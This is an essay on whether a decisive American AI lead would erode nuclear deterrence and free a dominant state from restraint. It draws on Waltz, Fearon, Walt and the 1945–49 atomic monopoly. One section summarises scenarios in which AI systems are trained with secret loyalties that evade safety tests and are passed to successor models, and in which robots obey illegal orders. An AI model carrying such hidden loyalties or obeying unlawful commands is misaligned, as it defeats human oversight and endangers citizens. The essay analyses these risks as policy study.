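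Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers rely mainly on low-frequency sound, which travels far but becomes distorted, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could help by combining weak signals from many sources, including sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that might pick up faint wakes. Fleets of underwater drones could then follow any submarines the sensors found.

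However, the drones have limited endurance, and an ocean-wide network would need millions of sensors, including some in waters where a rival could sabotage them. A defender can jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. Missing one submarine could ruin the attack, since it might carry as many as 200 warheads. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A rival's submarines can therefore become vulnerable for years at a time, although Winter-Levy says the United States never came close to being able to destroy them all.

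Mobile missiles on land are more exposed. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which crews hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud cover. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can review, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. In most public models of an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so a larger area takes more nuclear warheads.

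A launcher that travels at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where a satellite saw it an hour ago, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. Faster analysis that cut the hour to 30 minutes would shrink the area to about 1,250 square kilometres, because the area depends on the square of the elapsed time. But a land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China, and the launcher can keep moving during the flight. Better software cannot remove that delay, though an attacker could shorten it by firing from closer range. The defender can also quadruple the area by driving twice as fast. Decoys and netting over roads are also cheap and don't require advanced AI.

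Command systems are the hardest part to assess. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts, and some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground. AI will not help a bomb reach a bunker that deep, but it might help hackers disable warning systems or block launch orders. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a disabled network might recover before the attacker had found all the weapons.

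Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. A British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if it detected signs that the country's command had been destroyed. These arrangements protect deterrence but raise the risk of accidental war.

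Missile defence is perhaps the least likely to succeed. A defender has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit the right ones. AI could improve tracking, help tell warheads from decoys and perhaps help make interceptors lighter. But decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and a rival can disguise its missile tests so that the defender trains its AI on misleading data. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

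A rival could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly cross an ocean by itself. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

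### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose that a rival has 600 warheads and that an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, six warheads would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99^600, or about 0.24%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attack would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each one. With 1,000 warheads and the original 99% chance, ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would fall to about 0.004%.

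These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. This is unrealistic because warheads on the same submarine or in the same depot survive or are destroyed together. The table keeps the arsenal at 600 warheads and changes the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The attack destroys each warhead independently with 99% probability | 6 | 0.24% |
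| The warheads sit in 60 groups of ten, and the attack destroys each group independently with 99% probability | 6 | 55% |
| A single method destroys the whole arsenal with 99% probability and otherwise fails completely | 6 | 99% |
| The attack destroys each warhead independently with 99% probability, and missile defences stop 90% of the rest | 0.6 | 55% |

Correlation makes complete success far more likely, but it also makes failure much worse. If an attacker relied on one AI system to find every launcher, a decoy that fooled the system once could fool it everywhere. The attacker would then face all 600 warheads instead of six. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so the 99% figure would be an estimate from simulations. If a president thought there was a 5% chance that the rival had found an unknown way to defeat the whole method, the risk of massive retaliation would be at least 5%, however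 well the system performed in tests.

The last row shows why examining submarines, launchers and interceptors one at a time can be misleading. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that missile defences let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike. Two systems that would each fail alone could together give the attacker a better-than-even chance of escaping unharmed. But this calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently, and that the first missiles to get through have not disabled the defences' radars.

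A decisive advantage would also have to work against every nuclear rival. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes a nuclear order that has gone from two leading powers to three. An American attack that disarmed China would leave Russia's arsenal intact, and Russian leaders would have good reason to think they would be attacked next.

How many surviving warheads are enough to restrain a leader is a political question. Most academic theorists hold that even 10% of a large arsenal would do unacceptable damage, so the ability to destroy the other 90% changes little. American governments have long favoured "damage limitation" because they see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A president who took that view might threaten a rival with more confidence after a large improvement in AI, even without hope of a perfect strike. Waltz thought a few missiles would deter an American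 president, but he assumed the president would see the risk as he did.

### Who expects a decisive advantage, and who doubts it

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more cautious but take the possibility seriously. They describe a "strategic monopoly", in which one state overturns the nuclear balance and leaves its rivals subject to its will. AI might make submarines detectable, locate every mobile launcher or produce a working missile shield. They also expect some of the most important weapons to be ones nobody has yet imagined, because superintelligence would speed up military invention as a whole.

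Fearon objects to this last step in particular. He argues that if one may imagine any capability that the laws of physics allow, no defence is possible and no policy makes sense. He thinks it more useful to ask what even a superintelligent system could not do. It could not predict a general's target if the general chose by tossing a coin in private. It could not reliably estimate the chance that an untried operation with thousands of uncertain steps would succeed. Its designs would also have to pass through factories, budgets and military organisations, where people disagree and hold back information.

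Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data well enough to find a whole hidden arsenal may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. Winter-Levy wouldn't go that far. Rendall and his co-authors reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Their reply is fair, but it leaves the probability unknown, and a government needs some idea of that probability before it risks its cities on a first strike.

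Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy compares how quickly a leader turns AI progress into military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives a reason to worry that threatened states may adapt too slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, so a rapid series of breakthroughs could overtake defences that take a decade to build. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise thinks a large AI lead could end the long period in which the certainty of retaliation has limited war between great powers.

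The leading state would also need time to fill the oceans with sensors or deploy thousands of interceptors, and its rivals would probably notice the work and respond. But its analysis of data it already holds could improve quickly, and rivals might never find out. This suggests that mobile launchers would become vulnerable sooner than submarines, and that a state relying mainly on launchers would have reason to worry first.

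AI can help those who hide as well as those who search. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) advises the American military to use AI to deceive enemies, field more weapons and resist cyberattack. A rival can follow the same advice. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) goes further and sees a good deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence.

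The doubters have the stronger case if the lead is only a few months, which is roughly what current comparisons of American and Chinese models show. A lead that short gives the leading state little time to build the hardware for a disarming strike, and rivals have many cheap ways to respond. The doubters' case is weaker if AI systems improve one another as quickly as Aschenbrenner thinks possible. Lalwani accepts that such rapid progress could change the outlook for nuclear deterrence, and she wants governments to prepare for it even if they consider it unlikely. Mitre and colleagues, who edited the RAND collection, admire Fearon's argument but add that even if he is right, leaders may act on what they believe about AI.

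### Dominance below the nuclear threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for military dominance that leaves nuclear deterrence intact. A cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure or a new generation of drones might create such dominance. It falls between the partial and decisive leads, because nuclear-armed rivals could still protect their survival but not necessarily their other interests.

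Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. North Korea can therefore deter an invasion, since Kim Jong Un presumably cares more about keeping power than his enemies care about removing him. But few governments would risk their cities for a disputed reef or a favourable trade agreement. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory of marginal value from a nuclear power, or defeat an opponent without nuclear weapons.

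Most states have no nuclear weapons, and some of these also have no ally that would risk nuclear war for them. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to leave the leading state unchecked in its dealings with this second group, as the United States was in Central America in Waltz's account. The worry about capricious policy could therefore apply to them even if China and Russia remained fully able to retaliate. A balance among the nuclear powers would also do little for them unless one of those powers chose to protect them.

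### Espionage, diffusion and supply chains

Rivals might also narrow the lead, most quickly by theft. Miles Brundage, writing in the same RAND collection as Fearon, judges that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their models. He expects other countries to remain close behind the United States by default, held back mainly by a shortage of computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that an AI system that would give a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems might not give one over rivals only slightly behind.

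Rivals cannot fully rely on stealing the leading state's AI models to check its power. A rival with few chips could run a stolen model much less than its owner could. If the leader's systems were improving very fast, a copy from six months ago might be of little help. The leader could also use its better AI to protect the next model. Espionage is therefore probably a stronger check on a leader whose progress is steady than on one whose progress is rapid, which is the scenario that worries people most.

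In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin relies more on the ordinary spread of technology. He notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and argues that AI will spread more easily, since software and know-how are almost impossible to secure. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, which gives him direct knowledge of both countries' industries and perhaps makes him sympathetic to trade between them.

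He also points out that armed forces are slow to adopt new models. The Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve one for sensitive work, and in recent operations against Iran it reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. A two-year lead in the laboratory could be much smaller in the field. But these delays slow the leader down however it behaves, so unlike a rival's power to retaliate, they give it no reason to behave well.

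Suppliers could check the leading state, because they can respond to what it does. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states all hope to become strong in some part of the AI supply chain, according to Segal, and a country that made something essential could threaten to withhold it. However, several of these suppliers depend on the United States for their defence, so they would hesitate to use this power against it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to make advanced chips at home, which would reduce its exposure to a crisis over Taiwan and leave foreign suppliers with less influence. Chips already in American data centres would keep working during any embargo. Suppliers would therefore have the most influence while the lead was partial and the leader still needed new chips to extend it.

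## Would a leader without rivals become capricious and expansive?

Waltz thought that if a state did escape all of these checks, its foreign policy would follow its domestic impulses. He had in mind the United States of the 1990s, which still relied on large numbers of soldiers and officials to carry out its policies and on allies to lend it bases. A government that depends on people has to take some account of what they will accept, and a state with a decisive advantage in AI might need far fewer soldiers and officials.

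### Cheap mistakes and growing interests

A state without an equal rival loses money and lives in a foolish war but stays safe, so its government can persist in a failing policy for as long as its public tolerates it. Stephen Walt, a Harvard realist who studied under Waltz, describes the United States after the Cold War this way in *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026). He thinks it became "careless and willful" because it faced no powerful opponents, and he counts the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq among the results.

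About 4,500 American service members died in Iraq. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of individual deaths, has recorded close to 200,000 violent civilian deaths there since the 2003 invasion. Insurgents and militias caused many of these deaths, but they did so in the disorder that the invasion created. The United States also spent a great deal of money and lost a great deal of goodwill, yet no other state could exploit its mistake by attacking it.

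Iraq is an imperfect example because the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Americans feel unsafe. But al-Qaeda could not punish an American blunder as the Soviet Union might have done. It gave Americans a motive for war without giving their government much reason to be careful about which war to fight. In Waltz's argument, restraint depends on a rival strong enough to make mistakes dangerous, so fear of a weaker enemy is not enough.

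AI could further reduce the harm a leader suffers from its own mistakes. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that the citizens of a republic would hesitate before a war because they would have to fight and pay for it. A government with autonomous weapons could spare its citizens the fighting, and rapid economic growth might cover much of the expense. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system able to overwhelm the armies of great powers would threaten the survival of the state that built it if that state lost control of it. This gives the leader a strong reason to build AI carefully, but little reason to treat its neighbours well.

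Domestic interests would also have more influence over foreign policy. Waltz noted that President Clinton promoted NATO's expansion in speeches in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, which had many voters of East European descent. He also quoted the economist Joseph Schumpeter on armies: "created by wars that required it, the machine now created the wars it required." Today's equivalent would include the Pentagon offices that run military AI projects, the companies that sell to them, and the firms that want foreign customers for American chips and models. While China remains a serious rival, officials can judge a proposal by whether it would help or hurt the United States against China. Without a rival, they would lack that standard, and the best-organised lobby would win more often.

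However, lobbies also use foreign rivals to justify what they want. AI companies regularly cite China when they ask for contracts or oppose regulation, and defence contractors cited the Soviet Union for decades. An outside threat disciplines policy only if officials can distinguish policies that address the threat from those that merely use it as a justification, and Waltz probably overstated how well they do this.

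The leader's interests would grow with its power. In Waltz's account, each country that joined NATO made trouble near its borders a concern for the whole alliance, and American officials felt they had to act to protect the alliance's credibility. He writes that economic growth likewise "widens the range of a state's interests".

A country with a decisive advantage in AI would also have an interest in keeping it. Any foreign laboratory that might catch up would threaten the leader's position, so the leader would have a standing reason to inspect, restrict or disable other countries' AI programmes. Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement already includes a regime to stop the most dangerous technology from spreading, which somebody would have to enforce. Such a regime may well be justified, as nuclear non-proliferation arguably is. But the leader would decide what counted as a violation, and a country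 that disagreed would have nowhere to appeal. The leader could end up supervising much of the world's research this way, even if it wanted no territory.

AI might also reduce a leader's other interests abroad. A country with abundant machine labour and cheap energy could need less from foreigners and might ignore them. Waltz counted neglect as a form of caprice. Neglect could kill many people if the leader alone could stop an engineered pandemic, but it is a different danger from conquest. Waltz's argument gives more reason to expect an unreliable leader than an expansionist one.

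### The position and the person

Waltz and Lord Acton, who said that power tends to corrupt, warned of dangers that need different remedies. Term limits can remove presidents before power corrupts them, but each new president would inherit the same freedom from outside pressure. Pointing to a president's decency and modesty therefore addresses Acton's concern but not Waltz's.

AI makes it harder to separate the two worries. Waltz could largely ignore individual leaders because many people normally help make and carry out a large state's policy, and they can block one person's whims. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says his main fear about autonomous weapons is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The characters of those few people would then matter a great deal. The state's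 lack of rivals and its leader's freedom from internal checks would each make the other more dangerous.

### A state that needs fewer people

Proponents of American superiority fear that AI could free a dictator from relying on soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, extends this worry to established democracies and describes three ways AI could end a leader's dependence on other people.

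A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone inside an AI company could train systems with secret loyalties, which would pass safety tests and train the next generation of systems to have the same loyalties. A few people could also restrict access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a seizure of power, design weapons or hack into the military's robots. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so the people seizing power would not need to control the whole army.

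In Forethought's military scenario, nobody has to start with bad intentions. During a crisis with a rival power, officials buy robots to replace soldiers and rush to deploy them. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority. Some of the robots later carry out an illegal order because nobody told them to refuse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower version without a coup. Elections continue, but AI systems do more of the work of government, and citizens find the systems' decisions too complicated to understand or dispute. A state that depends less on its people has less need to make democratic concessions and loses less by withdrawing civil liberties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also discusses the risks that liberal democracies become authoritarian and that a country turns a temporary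 technological lead into permanent dominance.

If a country had a decisive AI advantage, anyone who seized its government would gain that advantage too, and Forethought warns that they could then effectively control the rest of the world. Foreign governments would have to worry about every group that might later take power in Washington, as well as the current administration. Rivals with comparable AI could at least resist such a group from outside.

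Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory in the race could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. They assume, as many proponents of racing do, that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage over other states. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled the system would then also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States. They add that a race would make the project hurried and secret, leaving the public little say in it.

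Katzke and Futerman draw on *Bounding Power ~ ∞*, a 2024 essay by the political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh on superintelligence and republican constitutions. In the republican tradition, a constitution keeps people safe by dividing and limiting power, so that no ruler can use the means of violence at will. It works when citizens, courts and legislatures together are strong enough to enforce the limits. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could enforce limits on something as powerful as superintelligence. If nobody could, they write, the best remaining hope would be an "enlightened despotism", which the American founders set out to avoid.

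Whether power abroad would lead to power at home depends on what the AI can do. An American president can order the launch of hundreds of nuclear weapons, but this has given no president any power over Congress, because a president can't govern Chicago by threatening to destroy it. A missile shield or a method for finding submarines would be similarly useless against domestic opponents. But a government can aim surveillance, persuasion and small armed drones at particular people, so the worry is strongest for a lead built on these, or on a general superintelligence that could produce all of them.

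AI systems could also guard the law better than soldiers do. Katzke and Futerman want such systems to put constitutional principles above their operators' instructions, and a machine that did so reliably could not be bribed or frightened into joining a coup. This protection would depend largely on who wrote the principles and who could change them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, also warn of the opposite failure, an "absent Leviathan", in which companies and other groups with AGI grow so capable that the state loses its authority over them. Limiting the government's power but not private power could push a country toward that failure.

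The link between outside rivals and freedom at home is also less simple than the realist case suggests. Governments have often violated their citizens' rights most severely while facing a real enemy. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) objects to centralising AI to compete with China, because a democracy cannot "beat China at centralization" and gives up its own strength by trying. If rivalry encourages secrecy and concentration of power, removing the rival might make a democracy freer.

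It might, but only if the state gave up what it had built during the race. A government that had automated its army and intelligence services to stay ahead of China would still have them after winning, and its citizens would have fewer ways to force it to change.

### Elections, courts and the Pentagon dispute

Defenders of American leadership can answer that democracies correct their mistakes. The Iraq war partly supports them. Voters re-elected President Bush in 2004, more than a year after the invasion, but gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress in 2006. Bush responded by sending more troops. The last American combat forces left in December 2011 under President Obama, who had opposed the war from the start. Elections did change the policy, but this took about eight years, and American casualties were a large part of the reason voters wanted the change. A leader with a decisive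 advantage in AI might disarm a rival in days without losing anyone, so voters would have neither the time to intervene nor the casualties that turned them against the Iraq war.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes ways to strengthen the checks at home. He wants autonomous weapons to be accountable to courts and legislation rather than blindly follow orders, and suggests that judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch". He would ban the use of these weapons inside the country and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for domestic surveillance. He would also give anyone facing government action a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own.

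Amodei has good reason to want these measures now. He argues that AI tools could get around the safeguards that keep a democracy's military and intelligence services from turning on its own people, because they need so few operators, and that some of those safeguards are already eroding. His measures would make a coup or domestic repression harder, but a president could still threaten a weak foreign country with autonomous weapons under a lawful order if Congress agreed or did not object.

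A dispute between Amodei's company, Anthropic, and the Pentagon has tested how American institutions treat limits on military AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts it from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

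The courts have split. A November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

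On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

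The government's position is reasonable. Elected officials, not Anthropic, should decide how the armed forces fight, within laws that Congress passes. A company's terms of service are a poor substitute for legislation, and Anthropic is defending its own business as well as a principle. But "any lawful use" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and Amodei argues that current civil liberties law did not anticipate what AI can infer from widely available data. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, so that no single group can control it all. If the government can exclude a provider for refusing a contract term, the others will be less likely to refuse.

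The dispute provides little evidence for or against Waltz's main claim, because the United States still has a capable rival and Hegseth wanted unrestricted models as part of a strategy to stay ahead of it. A government that pushes against a domestic limit while competing might behave differently with no rival left. The dispute does suggest that domestic checks are real but slow and uncertain. Eight months after Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, judges still disagreed about whether he could punish the company for refusing.

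### Ikenberry's reply

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers a different reason for confidence. In his 2001 book *After Victory*, he argues that a state that has won a great war can dominate the others, abandon them, or build an order that they will accept. Domination is hard to sustain because the winner has to keep coercing everyone. A farsighted winner therefore agrees to work through institutions that make its behaviour more predictable and give weaker states a say, and in return those states accept its leadership. Ikenberry thinks a democracy can make this bargain more easily because foreigners can follow its debates and lobby its officials. His main example is the United States after 1945, which helped set up NATO and the Bretton Woods system of international finance.

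These institutions lasted well beyond the Soviet threat that had helped justify them. Waltz admitted he had expected NATO to dwindle and eventually disappear. Many governments also seemed to prefer American leadership to the alternatives. An essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (1998) noted that foreign capitals complaining about American dominance were almost universally afraid of a weakened American presidency, and concluded that the problem of American hegemony was much smaller than it looked. On this view, resentment of a powerful ally is normal and doesn't mean the ally is dangerous.

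Waltz replied that NATO survived because Washington wanted to keep its hold over European foreign and military policy. When France and Germany considered a separate European defence identity in 1991, Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew wrote to warn the European members against forming independent positions. In 1971 President Nixon broke with the Bretton Woods rules when they no longer suited the United States. Both examples show a leading state using or discarding institutions as it pleased, but they do not show that the institutions had no effect, because a government that wants to break its own rules still has to decide whether doing so is worth the trouble.

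Ikenberry's argument has a more serious weakness when applied to AI. His victorious state accepts limits partly because it expects its advantage to fade. It gives up some freedom while it is strong in exchange for rules that will still favour it when it is weaker. A state that believed its advantage was permanent would have much less reason to make that trade. So the "eternal 1991" that Amodei hoped for in 2024 would remove one of the leader's best incentives to accept limits. A lead that everyone expected to be temporary would preserve that incentive, though it would also give the leader a reason to hurry.

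### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The most encouraging precedent for how a democratic leader would behave is the four years in which only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union, although its officials expected a long struggle with Stalin and knew he was trying to build a bomb. If the United States behaved moderately then, it might do so again with decisive AI superiority.

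The monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. According to declassified US figures, the stockpile held 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The historian David Alan Rosenberg showed in his 1983 article *The Origins of Overkill* that none of the bombs in the early stockpile was ready for use, and that a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers able to carry them.

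In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities with 133 atomic bombs would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile Soviet troops could have advanced into Western Europe. American forces had shrunk from about 12 million in 1945 to roughly 1.5 million by 1947, largely because soldiers and their families wanted them home.

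Stalin was not very impressed by the American atomic monopoly. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin that June. Truman sent about 60 bombers of the type that had attacked Hiroshima to Britain as a signal, but none of them could carry atomic bombs. The United States was nowhere near having a decisive strategic advantage.

Incapacity therefore explains much of this restraint, but Truman's reluctance also mattered. In July 1948 he refused the military's request to take custody of the bombs, which stayed with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. He told its chairman, David Lilienthal, that the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people.

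The next few years are a better test of restraint because the American nuclear stockpile was growing fast, from 299 weapons in 1950 to 1,169 in 1953. The Soviet Union had far fewer weapons and few good ways to deliver them to American cities, yet the United States did not attack, even during the Korean War. American power was not unchecked, since Soviet forces could have done terrible damage to Europe in return, but the record is evidence against the view that a strong state will always attack a weaker rival while it can. In the same period, though, the United States helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, neither of which could hit back.

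Truman's reasons might not carry over to AI. He recoiled from killing hundreds of thousands of people, but an AI system that could disable a rival's command network or quietly ruin its laboratories might give a president most of the benefits of victory with few visible deaths. Unlike the atomic bomb, it would not need a team of 39 to assemble it, and it might not need a separate civilian agency to hand it over.

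### Would allies hold the leader back?

Amodei's strategy relies on a coalition, whose members might restrain the strongest of them. The history of the atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain had contributed scientists and early research and shared control over much of the uranium from the Belgian Congo.

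In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off most nuclear cooperation. In January 1948 Britain gave up its formal right of consent and agreed to let the United States have the Congo's uranium for two years in exchange for limited technical information. Britain was the closest ally the United States had and held a share in an essential material, but it lost this veto within five years of gaining it, more than a year before the American monopoly ended.

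This fits Waltz's observation that victorious coalitions tend to break up. The last four great coalitions, two against Napoleon and one in each world war, collapsed once they had won. Their members had joined because they feared the same enemy, and victory removed that threat. A coalition of democracies that defeated every rival in AI would lose its common purpose just when its strongest member became hardest to control.

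Until then, today's allies have more to bargain with than most. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI processors need, and Japanese firms dominate the supply of several specialised chemicals used in chipmaking. Because each country controls a different bottleneck, each could use its influence without a coalition.

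In Waltz's account of alliances, allies before 1914 were roughly equal and none could safely lose another, so each had influence over the rest. After 1945, NATO and the Warsaw Pact were closer to guarantees from one strong state to many weaker ones. France left NATO's military command and China left the Soviet bloc, and neither departure upset the balance between the superpowers. In an AI coalition, the United States would provide most of the military protection, as it did in NATO, but it would depend on its partners for chips, as the powers of 1914 depended on one another for troops.

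So far Washington has mostly influenced its foreign chip suppliers and their governments, rather than the reverse. The Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced machine to China after American pressure in 2019. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of an American rule, and the Netherlands and Japan tightened their export controls in 2023 after Washington had tightened its own. Washington has leverage over all these firms because American companies supply them with essential parts and software. But the suppliers had no strong reason to refuse to limit sales to China, so their compliance doesn't prove that they would help an American government do something they considered reckless.

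Allies had little success when they did resist the United States on a matter of war. France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil. The United States changed its plans for the northern front and invaded anyway.

The terms of the coalition could improve these odds. Amodei proposes sharing chips freely, which would let Europeans, Japanese and South Koreans build their own advanced models. Layne uses the term "leash-slipping" for states that build up their forces to gain an independent foreign policy, not because they fear an attack from the dominant power. Allies with their own advanced AI could gain similar independence, and an American president who wanted their help would have to listen to them. But Amodei doesn't propose giving partners a vote on how the United States uses its AI. If they want one,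 they should ask for it while American companies still need their machines, memory and chips.

### Walt on predatory hegemony

Walt's 2026 essay is the strongest recent realist criticism of American behaviour. He argues that under President Trump the United States has become a "predatory hegemon" that treats every relationship as a contest and tries to extract concessions and shows of deference from allies as well as adversaries. All great powers sometimes exploit others, but Walt thinks this government differs in treating its partners much like its rivals.

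Walt's examples fit the description of policy driven by internal impulse fairly well. In July 2025 Trump imposed a 40% tariff on Brazil in a failed attempt to get its government to pardon former president Jair Bolsonaro, a political ally. He raised a tariff on Canada by ten percentage points after the province of Ontario ran a television advertisement he disliked. He has also threatened European countries over Greenland. After the United States threatened tariffs and sanctions, other governments postponed for a year a vote on a plan to reduce shipping emissions. The White House defends this approach as getting fairer terms for American farmers and workers, and says it has brought in trillions of dollars in investment, though Walt replies that the true figure is far lower.

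Walt argues that the United States has become more predatory as its relative power has declined, which fits poorly with Waltz's theory. In his account, the country was careless in the 1990s and 2000s, when it had no equal, but it directed its hostility at declared enemies and largely spared its allies. If freedom from rivals were the main cause of predatory behavior, the United States should have treated its allies worst then. Walt instead blames Trump's view of all relationships as transactions, which he thinks experienced advisers kept in check during the first term. Because this explanation depends on a leader and the people around him, it is closer to Acton's view than to Waltz's. Walt is also a critic, and a sympathetic observer would describe some of the same episodes as hard bargaining.

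One comparison in the essay supports Waltz more directly, because it shows how the same president treated different countries. Trump suspended his trade war with China and shelved plans to punish its Ministry of State Security for a hacking campaign against American officials. China controls the supply of refined rare earths and has an economy that rivals America's, while Brazil and Canada had much less to threaten him with. Brazil did get some tariff relief in November 2025, but mainly because the tariffs had helped raise food prices for American consumers.

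Walt expects predation to fail because other countries can trade with China, arm themselves or find new partners. That forecast depends on the world having several great powers. A US government with a decisive lead in AI could deny other countries those alternatives, and it could treat China as the current government has treated Brazil. Whether it did so would depend on who was in office and how much Americans had to pay for it.

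## Could rivals' alarm lead to sabotage or preventive war?

If China's leaders waited to see how an American government with a decisive lead would treat them, it would be too late to do anything about it. To prevent such a lead, they would have to act before the United States had done them any harm. How far they would go depends on how bad they expect the outcome to be and what they would have to sacrifice to stop it. The most extreme option is preventive war, which a state begins now because it expects to be much weaker later.

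### The commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. If two governments agree on each side's chance of winning, they could divide whatever is in dispute roughly in proportion to those chances and avoid the fighting. Both should therefore prefer some peaceful bargain to war, and a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach one.

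One of his explanations is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit power it will gain later. A state that is about to become much stronger might promise its rival a permanent fair share in return for being left alone now. Once it is stronger, it will have every reason to ask for more, and under anarchy nobody can hold it to its word. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

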